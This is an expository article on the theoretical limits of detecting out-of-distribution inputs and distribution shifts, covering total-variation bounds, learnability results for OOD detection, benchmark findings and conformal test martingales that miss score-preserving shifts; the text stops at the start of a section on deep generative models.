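# Theoretical limits on detecting unknown unknowns and undetectable distribution shifts

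## What a detector observes and what can change

Machine-learning systems learn a task from examples. For instance, an algorithm can train a program to tell cats from dogs by adjusting it until its answers match the labels in its training data, which might be thousands of photographs marked "cat" or "dog". This does not guarantee that the program will work on other kinds of photographs. People who run such systems therefore often add a detector, a second component that raises an alarm or makes the system abstain when conditions differ from those of training. Some detector failures are engineering faults that a better method can fix. Others occur because the detector has too little information, and no method can fix those without more information or a defensible assumption about what can change.

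A probability distribution says how likely each thing is to turn up. In this setting the thing is a pair: an input x, such as a photograph, and its correct answer y, the label. The joint distribution of the two splits into factors,

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x),

where P(x) gives the frequency of each input and P(y | x) the probability of each answer given that input. Data from the distribution that produced the training data are in-distribution (ID). Data from a different one are out-of-distribution (OOD). A distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution in training and the joint distribution in use.

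### Kinds of shift

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the correct answer for each input stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then tested on cartoons of them, for which the correct labels are still "cat" and "dog".

Concept shift changes P(y | x), so the same input has a different correct answer. The textbook's example is the name for soft drinks, which varies by region in the United States. Definitions differ on whether P(x), the distribution of inputs, must stay the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) requires this, whereas *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) also allows cases in which P(x) changes. Concept shift is called pure when P(x) does not change.

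Label shift is easiest to see with the joint distribution factored the other way round, as P(y) P(x | y). The class frequencies P(y) change, while the distribution of inputs within each class, P(x | y), stays the same. During an influenza season, for example, more patients have influenza, but it causes the same symptoms as before. A cough is therefore more likely to mean influenza than it was in summer, so P(y | x) also changes, even though the definition of the disease has not.

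Semantic shift occurs when inputs come from classes that were absent in training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that is shown an airplane, so neither available label is correct.

The support of a distribution is the region of input space in which it can produce data. If cartoons lie outside the support of the training distribution, that distribution contains no P(y | x) for them, so there is nothing to compare the new P(y | x) with. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that the usual definitions of a shift in P(y | x) fail in this situation. Calling the cartoons a covariate shift therefore relies on knowing, from outside the data, that people would give the cartoon cat the same name.

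### Is it new, is it wrong, has the world changed?

People want a detector to help answer at least three questions: whether an input is new, whether the prediction on it will be wrong, and whether the world has changed. A yes to one of these questions does not guarantee a yes to the others.

An input can be unusual without the classifier getting it wrong or the distribution having changed, and both errors and shifts can occur when inputs look familiar. A classifier trained on photographs may still correctly label a cartoon cat, which is new to it. It may well mislabel a blurred photograph from the original collection, because the blur leaves the animal's identity unclear. At the start of an influenza season, the distribution of patients has changed even though every patient resembles some earlier one. A patient with a very rare disease can look unlike nearly everyone in the training data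 without any shift, since one such patient in a hundred thousand is expected under the training distribution. Li and colleagues make this last distinction explicitly, noting that an outlier may come from a sparse region of the training distribution and need not signal a shift.

Their main complaint concerns the first two questions. A popular family of detectors flags inputs when a classifier is unsure which of its known labels to assign. That uncertainty is evidence of possible error, but much weaker evidence that the input came from another distribution, because ID inputs can be ambiguous and a classifier can be confident about an OOD input such as an airplane. How much the mismatch matters depends on the use. A hospital that only wants to avoid wrong diagnoses has no reason to reject a scan from a new machine if its classifier classifies the scan correctly, but an engineer deciding when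 to retrain the classifier would want to know about the new machine.

### What "unknown unknown" has meant

The phrase "unknown unknowns" became famous through Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, who explained it as "things we don't know we don't know". Machine-learning researchers have since used it to mean several different things.

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) defines an unknown unknown as an error that a model makes with high confidence. Its example is a classifier that flags hate speech on web pages so that advertisers can avoid them. When the classifier passes a hateful page as harmless, usually nobody finds out. If one page in a thousand is hateful and the classifier is right on 95% of pages of either kind, a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that it missed. Attenberg and colleagues therefore paid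 people to find pages that would fool the classifier, and paid more when the classifier was more confident in its mistake. Of the pages submitted against the hate-speech classifier, 27% exposed an error, compared with 9% in an ordinary audit that sampled evenly across levels of confidence. In a quarter of the errors people found, the classifier had been fully confident that the page was harmless, so a detector that relied on the classifier's confidence would have missed them.

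Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, use the term in this sense and contrast it with known unknowns, the errors that a model makes with low confidence. In their example, the training data contain black dogs and white or brown cats, and the model confidently labels a white dog a cat because it used colour as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in training but has no stable connection with it. Their method finds such errors by asking a person for true labels. It assumes that the errors cluster in the available features, and they acknowledge that no learning algorithm would do better than blind search if the errors did not.

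Researchers on open set recognition, who study classifiers that will meet unfamiliar classes, use "unknown unknowns" to describe data. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) reserves "unknown unknown classes" for classes about which training supplied neither examples nor side-information, such as a description. *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) applies the phrase to inputs from unexplored distributions or classes, and adds that predictions on them are generally overconfident and false. *Detection of unknown unknowns in autonomous systems* (2026) uses the term in nearly the opposite sense, for scenarios absent from development and testing that are *not* out-of-distribution, because the machine's workings change while the distribution of its data stays the same.

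The loosest usage comes from AI safety. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a choice between steel and concrete in which a computer's estimate, with its stated uncertainty, favours steel. Someone who suspects that steel could fail in a way the computer's model leaves out, and that the stated uncertainty therefore doesn't cover, should pick concrete.

An unknown unknown is a situation or failure that the designers did not anticipate and the system does not flag. The term is used in different senses, and the distinction matters because a theorem about unseen classes does not necessarily apply to confident errors on seen ones.

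### The two-world argument

Most detectors reduce an input to a single score and compare it with a threshold. The false alarm rate is the share of ID data that the detector wrongly flags, and power is the share of shifted data that it correctly flags. Changing the threshold to flag more inputs raises both. Researchers who do not want to choose a threshold report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC), which is the probability that the score ranks a random ID input as more familiar than a random OOD input. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

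Nearly every limit on detection comes from comparing two worlds, one in which nothing has changed and one in which the shift has happened. P₀ and P₁ are the distributions of the detector's observation in these two worlds. An observation may be one photograph, a day's worth of photographs, or a stream of sensor readings. Any detector divides the possible observations into a set R that sets off the alarm and the rest, which do not. The false alarm rate is P₀(R), and the power is P₁(R).

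If P₀ and P₁ are the same distribution, these two numbers are equal for every choice of R, and therefore for every possible detector. A detector with a 5% false alarm rate will also raise an alarm 5% of the time after the change, which is no better than raising alarms at random at that rate. In the textbook's extreme case, all cats become dogs and all dogs become cats, while the photographs stay the same. This is pure concept shift, and a detector that receives only the photographs can't detect it any better than chance.

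When the two distributions differ a little, the detector can do a little better. The measure of "a little" is the total variation distance,

TV(P₀, P₁) = sup over R of |P₀(R) − P₁(R)|,

the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of observations. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same observation. Since the definition covers every R, it covers the detector's R, and therefore

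power ≤ false alarm rate + TV(P₀, P₁).

Rigollet and Hütter (2023), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, prove the companion result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which shows that the ceiling can be reached. The sum of a detector's two error probabilities, a false alarm in the first world and a miss in the second, is 1 + P₀(R) − P₁(R). This sum is smallest when R contains every observation that is more probable under P₁ than under P₀ and none that is less probable. The minimum is the overlap of the two distributions, which equals 1 − TV, so a detector with this R reaches the ceiling at its own false alarm rate.

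Building a detector that reaches the ceiling requires knowledge of both P₀ and P₁. Designers have samples from P₀ but often none from P₁, so real detectors usually fall short. A better score cannot raise the ceiling, because any rule based on the score is already a rule based on the observation, and computing the score can only preserve or lose differences between P₀ and P₁. Adding a few true labels, a second sensor or a record of the system's past behavior can raise it, because a richer observation changes P₀ and P₁ themselves and may make them easier to distinguish.

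### One input or a thousand

In a simple example, each input is a single number. Training inputs follow N(0, 1), the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and shifted inputs follow N(0.1, 1). At a 5% false alarm rate, the best detector for a single input flags every value above 1.645. It flags 5% of ID inputs and 6.1% of shifted inputs. No detector that judges a single input can flag a larger share of shifted inputs at that false alarm rate, even if its designer knew exactly which shift was coming.

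Now let the detector wait for 1,000 independent inputs and look at their mean. Averaging shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to about 0.032, so the 5% threshold drops to 0.052, and a shifted mean, centred on 0.1, clears it 93.5% of the time. The size of the batch makes all the difference:

| Inputs in the batch | Total variation distance | Ceiling on power (5% + distance) | Best power at 5% false alarms | AUROC |
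|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 9.0% | 6.1% | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.126 | 17.6% | 9.2% | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.383 | 43.3% | 26.0% | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.886 | 93.6% | 93.5% | 0.99 |

In the last two columns the detector scores whole batches, so the AUROC compares a random unshifted batch with a random shifted one. One detector has an AUROC of 0.76 but still misses three out of four shifted batches.

Evidence accumulates in this way because another measure of difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, adds up over independent observations, as Rigollet and Hütter show. For two bell curves of standard deviation 1, it is half the squared distance between the means, which here gives 0.005 for one input and 5 for a thousand. The total variation distance is at most the square root of this divergence, so while the sum is small, no detector can do much better than guessing. The sum can stay small even with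 many observations if the shift shrinks as the batch grows. In Rigollet and Hütter's example, a detector uses n observations to distinguish N(0, 1) from N(1/n, 1), and at n = 1,000 the best power is 5.3%. A thousand frames from one video also carry much less evidence than a thousand separate photographs, because the frames are not independent.

Some shifts can be detected much faster. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses the two-world argument to bound how well a customer can tell that a provider has altered the language model behind its online service. In one world the model is unaltered and answers a query with either of two tokens (word fragments), equally often; in the other it has been altered and always gives the first. The unaltered model gives the first token n times in a row with probability 1 in 2ⁿ. An alarm raised after five first tokens in a row therefore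 has a false-alarm rate of about 3%, within a 5% allowance, and always catches the altered model. With four queries the rate is about 6%, just over the allowance.

The bell-curve example also makes detection look easier because the detector only has to test for an increase in the mean. A detector that tests for a shift in either direction has to split its 5% false-alarm rate between the two tails, which lowers its power to 5.1% for one input and 88.5% for a thousand. A photograph can change in vastly more ways than a single number, which can only go up or down.

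A single-input detector can make the system abstain on the input it is about to answer, and it easily catches extreme values. A value of 8 is far above the threshold of 1.645, but it moves the mean of a thousand inputs by only 0.008. A batch detector can pick up slight changes in frequency that no individual input reveals, but the system may have answered the whole batch before the detector raises an alarm. For photographs, which cannot be compared by a single mean, the textbook's method is to train a second classifier to distinguish training inputs from new ones. If it can do so on inputs held out from its own training, P(x) has changed. Batch comparison needs no labels, but the shift must affect enough of the batch. If only one input in ten comes from N(0.1, 1) and the rest are unchanged, the power of the thousand-input detector falls from 93.5% to about 9%.

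## Assumptions under which unseen classes can be detected

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that no algorithm can learn to detect every kind of unseen class. Their theorems concern very broad domain spaces, which are sets of the pairs of ID and OOD distributions that a detector must handle. Assumptions about the data make the domain space smaller, and *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) works out which assumptions are enough to make detection learnable. Its results are more positive, partly because it uses a weaker standard for learning.

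### Two meanings of "learnable"

In this setting the learner draws ID examples, sees no OOD examples, and returns a rule that accepts or rejects each new input. If a share α of the inputs in use are OOD, the rule's risk is the share of all inputs on which it is wrong:

risk = (1 − α) × false alarm rate + α × (1 − power).

The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. The learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of its rule is within ε of the lowest possible risk.

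Detection is *uniformly* learnable if some fixed number of examples, N(ε, δ), is enough for every pair in the domain space. It is *non-uniformly* learnable if the learner always stops eventually and meets the same accuracy guarantee when it does, but the number of examples it needs depends on the distribution and has no upper limit. With only non-uniform learnability, an engineer cannot know in advance how many examples will be needed, and a team with a fixed collection of photographs has no assurance that the collection is large enough.

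### A rule that never accepts an OOD input

Most of the positive results use a rule that Garov and Chaudhuri call the Maximal Zero OOD Risk Procedure. The learner takes its ID examples and considers every pair in the domain space whose ID distribution could have produced them. It rejects any input that the OOD distribution in at least one of these pairs could produce, and accepts the rest. Since the true pair is among those considered, the rule never accepts an OOD input. It may reject many ID inputs, though, and whether an assumption is useful depends on whether these false alarms disappear as examples accumulate.

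Suppose that inputs are single numbers and the designer knows that the ID and OOD supports are more than τ = 1 apart. The learner is trained on three ID examples, 2.0, 2.6 and 5.0. No OOD input can lie within 1 of any of these, so the learner accepts everything from 1.0 to 3.6 and from 4.0 to 6.0. It rejects 3.8, which is 1.2 away from the nearest examples and could be OOD. If the ID data are spread evenly between 2 and 6, the gap between 3.6 and 4.0 produces a false alarm rate of 10%. One more example at 4.3 closes the gap. The learner then accepts every ID input and no OOD input, because OOD inputs must lie below 1 or above 7.

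The number of examples needed depends on how widely the ID data can spread. If the designer also knows that no two ID inputs are more than R apart, the proof divides the space around the first example into M cells, each small enough that one example inside it makes the whole cell safe to accept. Cells that hold less than ε/M of the ID data can be left out, since together they add at most ε to the risk. About (M/ε) ln(M/ε) examples will probably include at least one from each remaining cell. In one dimension, with R = 10 and τ = 1, there are at most 20 cells, and roughly 2,400 examples bring the risk below 5% with 95% probability. In ten dimensions, the same R and τ allow about 10¹⁸ cells, and the formula gives about 10²¹ examples. Data that occupy only a few of the cells need far fewer examples, but the number of possible cells grows rapidly with dimension, and a photograph has many thousands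 of dimensions.

### Which assumptions are enough

Garov and Chaudhuri reach these results:

| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Supports more than τ apart | Yes | Yes if the ID support has a known maximum width, otherwise no |
| Disjoint supports, and the ID or OOD density is Hölder-continuous | Yes | Yes if the ID support has a known maximum width, otherwise no |
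| Disjoint supports, convex ID support | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| Disjoint supports, convex ID support, and the ID data have a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions, even with a known maximum width |

Disjoint supports mean that no input can come from both distributions, so a perfect rule exists, but the learner still can't find it. In a slightly simplified version of Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample, the ID data in one world are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. In each of the other worlds, the ID data skip a thin slice of that interval, and every OOD input is the same number, somewhere inside the slice. Suppose a learner in the first world stops after 10,000 examples. If the slice is a millionth wide, that many examples from the full interval would miss it 99% of the time, so the learner has almost no evidence on whether the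 slice is there. Because the slice could be anywhere, the learner must either reject most of the interval, which causes false alarms in the first world, or accept it and let OOD inputs through in one of the others. For every learner, some pair of ID and OOD distributions keeps the expected risk at α(1 − α) or above. If one input in ten is OOD, that minimum is 0.09, only slightly below the 0.10 risk of accepting every input.

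This disproves a conjecture of Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable if some available rule does nearly as well as possible on ID and OOD data at once, provided that the set of rules is simple enough for ordinary classification. The rules needed here accept the whole interval except one point. This set has a VC dimension of 1. VC dimension is the usual measure of a rule set's complexity, defined as the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Ordinary classification with such a simple set is easy because the learner gets examples of both inputs to accept and inputs to reject, whereas in detection it gets only examples to accept. A known maximum width doesn't help either, because the counterexample already fits inside an interval of length 1.

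A fixed gap τ between ID and OOD inputs rules out the thin slice, because no OOD input can be closer than τ to an ID example. Without a maximum width, however, the ID data can be scattered over any number of distant places, and the learner needs an example from nearly all of them.

Unseen classes can also be detected without a gap between the supports if one of the densities is Hölder-continuous. This means that its values at two points a distance d apart differ by at most C·d^γ, for constants C and γ that the designer has to know. If the OOD density has this property and the supports are disjoint, the OOD density is zero at every ID example and can rise only gradually nearby. With C and γ both equal to 1, at most 1% of OOD data can lie within 0.1 of a given ID example, and at most 0.01% within 0.01. The learner can therefore accept small neighbourhoods of its examples and shrink them until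 it misses a tolerably small share of OOD data. If only the ID density is Hölder-continuous, few ID inputs can lie near any OOD input, so the learner accepts regions in which its examples are dense.

A support is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the support is convex, the learner can accept every input that its examples enclose. This works well on a line, where the examples enclose the whole interval from the smallest to the largest. In a plane, nearly all the ID data might lie on the edge of a disc. The examples on the edge then form the corners of a polygon, and nearly every new ID input falls outside it, no matter how many corners it has. Requiring the ID data to have a density prevents this, because the edge has zero area and therefore zero probability under any density. But the data can still be concentrated in an arbitrarily thin band beside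 the edge, so no fixed number of examples is enough for every such density, even on a disc of known size.

Every row of the table assumes disjoint supports, a strong condition that rules out even normal distributions. A normal distribution gives some probability to every interval, so no other distribution can have a support disjoint from it. Garov and Chaudhuri remark that normal distributions, like other common ones, are Hölder-continuous, but that doesn't make their supports disjoint. The earlier example of N(0, 1) and N(0.1, 1) therefore doesn't satisfy the assumptions in any row.

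Overlap also undermines the common design in which a detector screens inputs and a classifier labels the ones the detector accepts. In one of Garov and Chaudhuri's examples, two known classes each account for 30% of inputs, an unseen class accounts for the other 40%, and all three produce the same inputs. The best detector accepts everything, because 60% of inputs come from known classes. The classifier must then guess between the two known classes, so the system is wrong 70% of the time, whereas rejecting everything would be wrong 60% of the time.

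### No free lunch

A general theorem explains why, in so many rows of the table, no fixed number of examples is enough. Garov and Chaudhuri's basic version shows that detection is not uniformly learnable in any domain space with two properties. First, if a pair of ID and OOD distributions is in the space, redistributing probability within their supports gives another pair in the space. Second, there are arbitrarily large sets of points for which every division into ID and OOD points occurs in some pair.

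Suppose a learner gets N examples from a domain of 3N points, of which 2N, chosen at random, are ID and the other N are OOD. At least N of the ID points remain unseen, and the learner cannot distinguish them from the OOD points. Rejecting every unseen point gives a false alarm rate of at least 50%, while accepting them all lets in every OOD input. If α is the fraction of inputs that are OOD, the expected risk is at least the smaller of α and (1 − α)/2. When one input in ten is OOD, this bound is 0.10, which a system with no detector also achieves.

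David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem (1996) shows that in ordinary supervised learning, all algorithms have the same expected error on inputs outside the training set when every possible assignment of correct answers to inputs is weighted equally. The common objection is that most of those assignments have no pattern, whereas real data do. *Overfitting has a limitation* (Suzuki and Wang, 2025) makes this objection quantitative by extending the theorem to non-uniform distributions. It shows that the number of examples needed grows with the exponential of the data's Rényi entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads over its possible values. That exponential is K for data spread evenly over K values, and much smaller for data concentrated on a few values, even if many others are possible.

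That reply is weaker against the detection theorem. Garov and Chaudhuri's result holds even if not every conceivable world is possible, since it also covers structured spaces, such as all pairs of distributions with a fixed gap between their supports. Someone who relies on structure has to specify it and show that it excludes the bad divisions. Suzuki and Wang also assume that training and test data come from the same distribution. Concentrated ID data reduce the number of regions the learner must cover, but don't indicate where OOD data will appear.

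The theorem describes a worst case. Garov and Chaudhuri suspect that an average-case analysis would give a less pessimistic result, since no adversary picks the data in ordinary benchmarks. But such an analysis would need a probability distribution over future novelties, which is a large assumption.

### Near and far classes in practice

Garov and Chaudhuri find it plausible that ID and OOD inputs have separated supports when they belong to different classes, especially in the internal features of a suitably trained neural network. They concede that their theory does not adequately explain why detectors succeed on such varied benchmarks.

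Digital photographs satisfy the gap assumption trivially. Two different photographs with whole-number pixel values differ by at least 1 in some pixel, so disjoint supports are more than half a unit apart. Pixel values also have a fixed range, so detection is uniformly learnable in theory, but with a gap this small the rule accepts only exact copies of its training photographs. A useful gap has to be large compared with the differences among ID photographs.

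Benchmarks offer indirect evidence. OpenOOD, a standard collection of tests, separates out-of-distribution (OOD) data into near-OOD data, which comes from unseen classes that resemble the known ones, and far-OOD data, whose content is substantially different. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, as an example. Other everyday photographs are near-OOD for CIFAR-10, and handwritten digits are far-OOD. These categories are based on meaning, so they do not establish any particular distance between supports.

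*Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) reports results for three networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The score in this table is the probability that the classifier gives to its top label:

| Network | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | Misses at 5% false alarms, near | Misses at 5% false alarms, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.735 | 0.860 | 82% | 52% |
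| ResNet-50 | 0.760 | 0.852 | 66% | 51% |
| Swin-T | 0.768 | 0.863 | 71% | 49% |

The paper's addition to this score lowers the near-OOD miss rate on ViT-B/16 to 69%. Near classes are harder for all three networks, as expected if separation matters, but the simple score misses about half the inputs even on far classes.

Better scores exist, but none is best in every setting. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on eight OOD data sets, using 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in how they were trained. The best detector had an average rank of 5.15 out of 21. The category of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of detector with network explained another 21%, far more than the detector or the network did alone.

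*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 detection scores and found that which ones perform best depends on how far the new data is from the training data. On VGG-13, a convolutional network, scores based on the classifier's raw outputs performed best on near data, and scores based on the geometry of its features became stronger on far data. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the best scores were often those that measure how badly a simple model of the in-distribution features reconstructs an input.

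They then tried to predict good detectors from the network's geometry alone, without OOD data. This worked between two convolutional networks, where the predicted shortlist reduced the average shortfall from the best detector by 55–80% compared with always using the strongest single score. On 47 ImageNet models, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well as the predicted one.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, note that detectors that work well on natural images often do much worse on medical and industrial ones. Their own detector, PRISM, combines features from early and late layers of the network and has the best average AUROC in their comparison across all three domains. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also claims steady average performance, but acknowledges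 that its method does not come first on every data set. A good average is useful to a designer who doesn't know which inputs to expect, but it covers only the data sets that researchers chose.

### Training with outliers

Many researchers give the detector examples of what to reject. Some use real images from other collections, a practice called outlier exposure. Others generate artificial outliers or use unlabelled deployment data, which mix ID and OOD inputs. This adds the assumption that the training outliers are representative enough that a boundary excluding them also excludes later OOD inputs. If that holds, the learner has examples from both sides of the boundary, and the problem becomes much closer to ordinary classification.

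With unlabelled data, a learner can detect the OOD inputs in the thin-slice counterexample. Suppose it receives 1,000 unlabelled inputs, a tenth of them OOD. About 100 of the inputs will be exactly the same number, whereas ID inputs almost never repeat, so the learner can reject that number and accept the rest. This requires the ID distribution to stay the same, since otherwise the repeated number could be an ID input that has become common. It also requires future OOD inputs to come from the same source as the present ones.

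Artificial outliers contain no new observations of the deployment environment. They are guesses about where OOD inputs will lie, perhaps informed by other data the generator was trained on. These guesses can be good. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports the best far-OOD results in its comparison, using outliers close to the ID data and only 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Methods trained on the full collection were typically better on near-OOD data, although their larger training set makes it hard to isolate the effect of the outliers. Outliers also do not guarantee an advantage. *RankOOD* (2025), which bases detection on the order in which a classifier ranks its classes, reports beating every outlier-exposure method in its far-OOD comparison on two of three ID data sets.

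A detector can become closely tied to the outliers used to tune it. In a cross-domain study, Krumpl and colleagues used one OOD data set at a time to decide how much weight a detector should give to each part of a network. The weights favoured early layers for one medical task, middle layers for another and late layers for ImageNet. Even two near-OOD sets for ImageNet led to different weights. A designer without representative outliers may lose little by using none, at least when choosing a detector's settings. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) reports that detectors tuned on ID data alone generally performed about as well on OpenOOD as they did when tuned with the benchmark's OOD data.

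## Data that change while a detector's score stays the same

A detector can give very different inputs the same score, so the data can change completely while the distribution of scores stays the same. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) demonstrated this in *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, using handwritten digits from the MNIST collection as training data and handwritten letters from the related EMNIST collection as shifted data. The score was the probability that a simple classifier, 92.6% accurate on digits, gave to its top label.

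For each digit in a test stream, Hallberg Szabadváry found the five letters whose scores were closest to the digit's and picked one at random. The new stream contained only letters, but its scores had almost the same distribution as the digits' scores. A test for change that monitored the scores behaved the same way on both streams. The same test quickly detected letters that had not been selected this way.

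Letters usually score differently from digits, so such a stream is unlikely to arise by accident. But an adversary who knew the scoring function could assemble one from a large enough pool of letters. This works for any scoring function, provided the pool contains letters at every score that digits produce.

### Betting against the p-values

This experiment uses a conformal test martingale, which measures evidence that the inputs are not exchangeable. Inputs are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally probable. This holds for independent inputs from one fixed distribution, but usually not for a stream whose distribution changes partway through.

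The test ranks each new score among the scores so far. If the k-th score is α_k, its p-value is

p_k = (number of scores below α_k + τ_k × number of scores equal to α_k) / k,

where the second count includes the new score itself and τ_k is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the inputs are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any rank, and the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

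A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the p-values are not evenly spread. Each bet must be fair if the p-values are evenly spread from 0 to 1. For example, she can use a bet that multiplies her capital by 1.5 − p, which averages 1 in that case. The martingale is her capital over time. If the inputs are exchangeable, Ville's inequality implies that her capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so an alarm set at 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever being false. If a shift moved all the p-values into the lower half and spread them evenly there, this bet would typically reach 20 after about 14 inputs. If they stay evenly spread from 0 to 1, her capital tends to shrink by about 4% per input.

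The p-values depend only on the order of the scores and the random tie-breakers. So if the inputs are independent and their scores keep the same distribution, the p-values stay evenly spread, and no betting strategy makes a profit on average. Hallberg Szabadváry proves this and states the converse without proof.

### Why more data do not help

The same limit applies to tests that involve no betting. Let s be the score, P the training distribution and Q the shifted one. If s(X) has the same distribution under P and Q, the two-world argument applies with the score as the observation, so any alarm rule based only on the score has power equal to its false alarm rate. If inputs are independent, a batch of scores also has the same distribution under P and Q, so collecting even a million inputs does not improve detection.

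*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that data can change without changing the distribution of a detector's scores whenever different training inputs can share a score, apart from cases with zero probability. Suppose a detector scores photographs A and B at 0.9 and C and D at 0.5, and all four are equally common in training. If the new data are half A and half C, half the scores are still 0.9 and half are still 0.5. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof to several shifts at once. Data that are half B and half D would also have these scores, so the scores can't be used to detect either shift or to tell the two apart.

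Real scores give the same value to far more inputs than this. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are 2^24,576 possible images. A 32-bit score has at most 2^32 values, so on average at least 2^24,544 images share each value. Most of those images are noise, unlike the letters in Hallberg Szabadváry's experiment.

A two-dimensional example makes the lost information visible. Training inputs are points (x₁, x₂) from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve in two dimensions, and the score is the logarithm of its density:

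log p(x₁, x₂) = −log 2π − r²/2, where r² = x₁² + x₂².

The score depends only on r, the distance from the centre. Rotating every point around the centre onto the ray that runs to the right therefore changes no scores. For example, (−1.2, 0.5), at distance 1.3, becomes (1.3, 0). A detector that flags points more than 2.45 from the centre has a false alarm rate of 5%, and its power after the change is also 5%. But every new point has a second coordinate of exactly zero, which almost never happens under the training distribution, so a detector that used the coordinates could identify the shift from one input.

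### A large shift that leaves predictions valid

*Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, January 2026) gives an earlier example. A forecaster predicts a number y from a number x. Both start out with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 1/2, so the best prediction of y is x/2. Her score is the density of the observed y given x, which depends only on the size of the prediction error, y − x/2. The setting is unusually favourable because she knows the original distribution exactly and learns the true y every time.

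After 10,000 examples the means move from (0, 0) to (20, 10), and another 10,000 examples follow. The old and new data form two completely separate clusters. But because the mean of y has moved by half as much as the mean of x, the errors have the same distribution as before, and the p-values stay uniform. The same is true for any shift along the line

change in mean of y = ρ (σ_y / σ_x) × change in mean of x,

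where ρ is the correlation and σ_x and σ_y are the standard deviations. A much smaller move to (2, 2) is off the line. It raised the martingale above 10^255.

The undetected shift does not harm the forecaster. Her prediction intervals still contain y as often as they should, and they are no wider than before. This is a covariate shift, since the relation between x and y is the same. She would need an alarm only if she wanted to know that the inputs were new. Hallberg Szabadváry describes the test as sensitive only to shifts that disrupt the guarantee on her predictions.

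That reassurance depends on her score including the true answer, because a conformal prediction interval is valid when the p-values of the true answers are uniform. In the handwriting experiment, the score was the classifier's top probability, which is computed without the true answer, so uniform p-values gave no assurance that the labels were right. Every label was wrong because the classifier could only answer with a digit.

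A forecast can get worse while its prediction intervals stay valid. In another Gaussian example from the October paper, the correlation is 0.8 and the score again ignores the sign of the error. Hallberg Szabadváry constructs a shift that preserves the sizes of the errors but makes most of them positive. In one version, about 97% of the errors that are one standard deviation in size are positive. The intervals still contain y at the stated rate, but the forecasts are systematically too low.

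### Splitting a shift into two parts

Most shifts alter the score somewhat, and the October paper measures how much of the change remains hidden. Let T be the distribution after the shift. Among all distributions with the same score distribution as P, there is one, Q\*, that is closest to T in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of difference that adds up over independent observations. Its density is

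q\*(z) = t(z) × p_S(s(z)) / t_S(s(z)),

where t is the density of T, and p_S and t_S are the densities of the scores under P and T. In other words, Q\* reweights the new data until their scores match the old ones, which is what the selection of letters did approximately. The divergence then splits into two parts:

D(P‖T) = D(P‖Q\*) + D(Q\*‖T).

The last term equals the divergence between the two score distributions and is the detectable part. No test that uses only this score can detect the other term.

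For example, let P be the two-dimensional standard Gaussian, let T be the same Gaussian with its mean moved to (3, 4), and let the score be the first coordinate. Q\* must match P in the first coordinate but can match T in the second, so its mean is (0, 4). The total divergence is half the squared distance between the means of P and T, which is 12.5. Of this, 4.5 is detectable and 8 is hidden.

The same calculation explains the forecaster's results. Her large shift has a divergence of 200 per example, none of it detectable. The small shift has a divergence of only 2.67 per example, but up to 0.67 of that is detectable, and this evidence adds up over 10,000 examples.

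### House numbers that score better than the training data

The best-known failures of this kind involve deep generative models, which are neural networks that learn the distribution of their training images well enough to produce new ones. Many of these models also assign a density to any image, often called its likelihood. In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed that a system should refuse inputs with a low density, and better generative models later seemed to make this practical.

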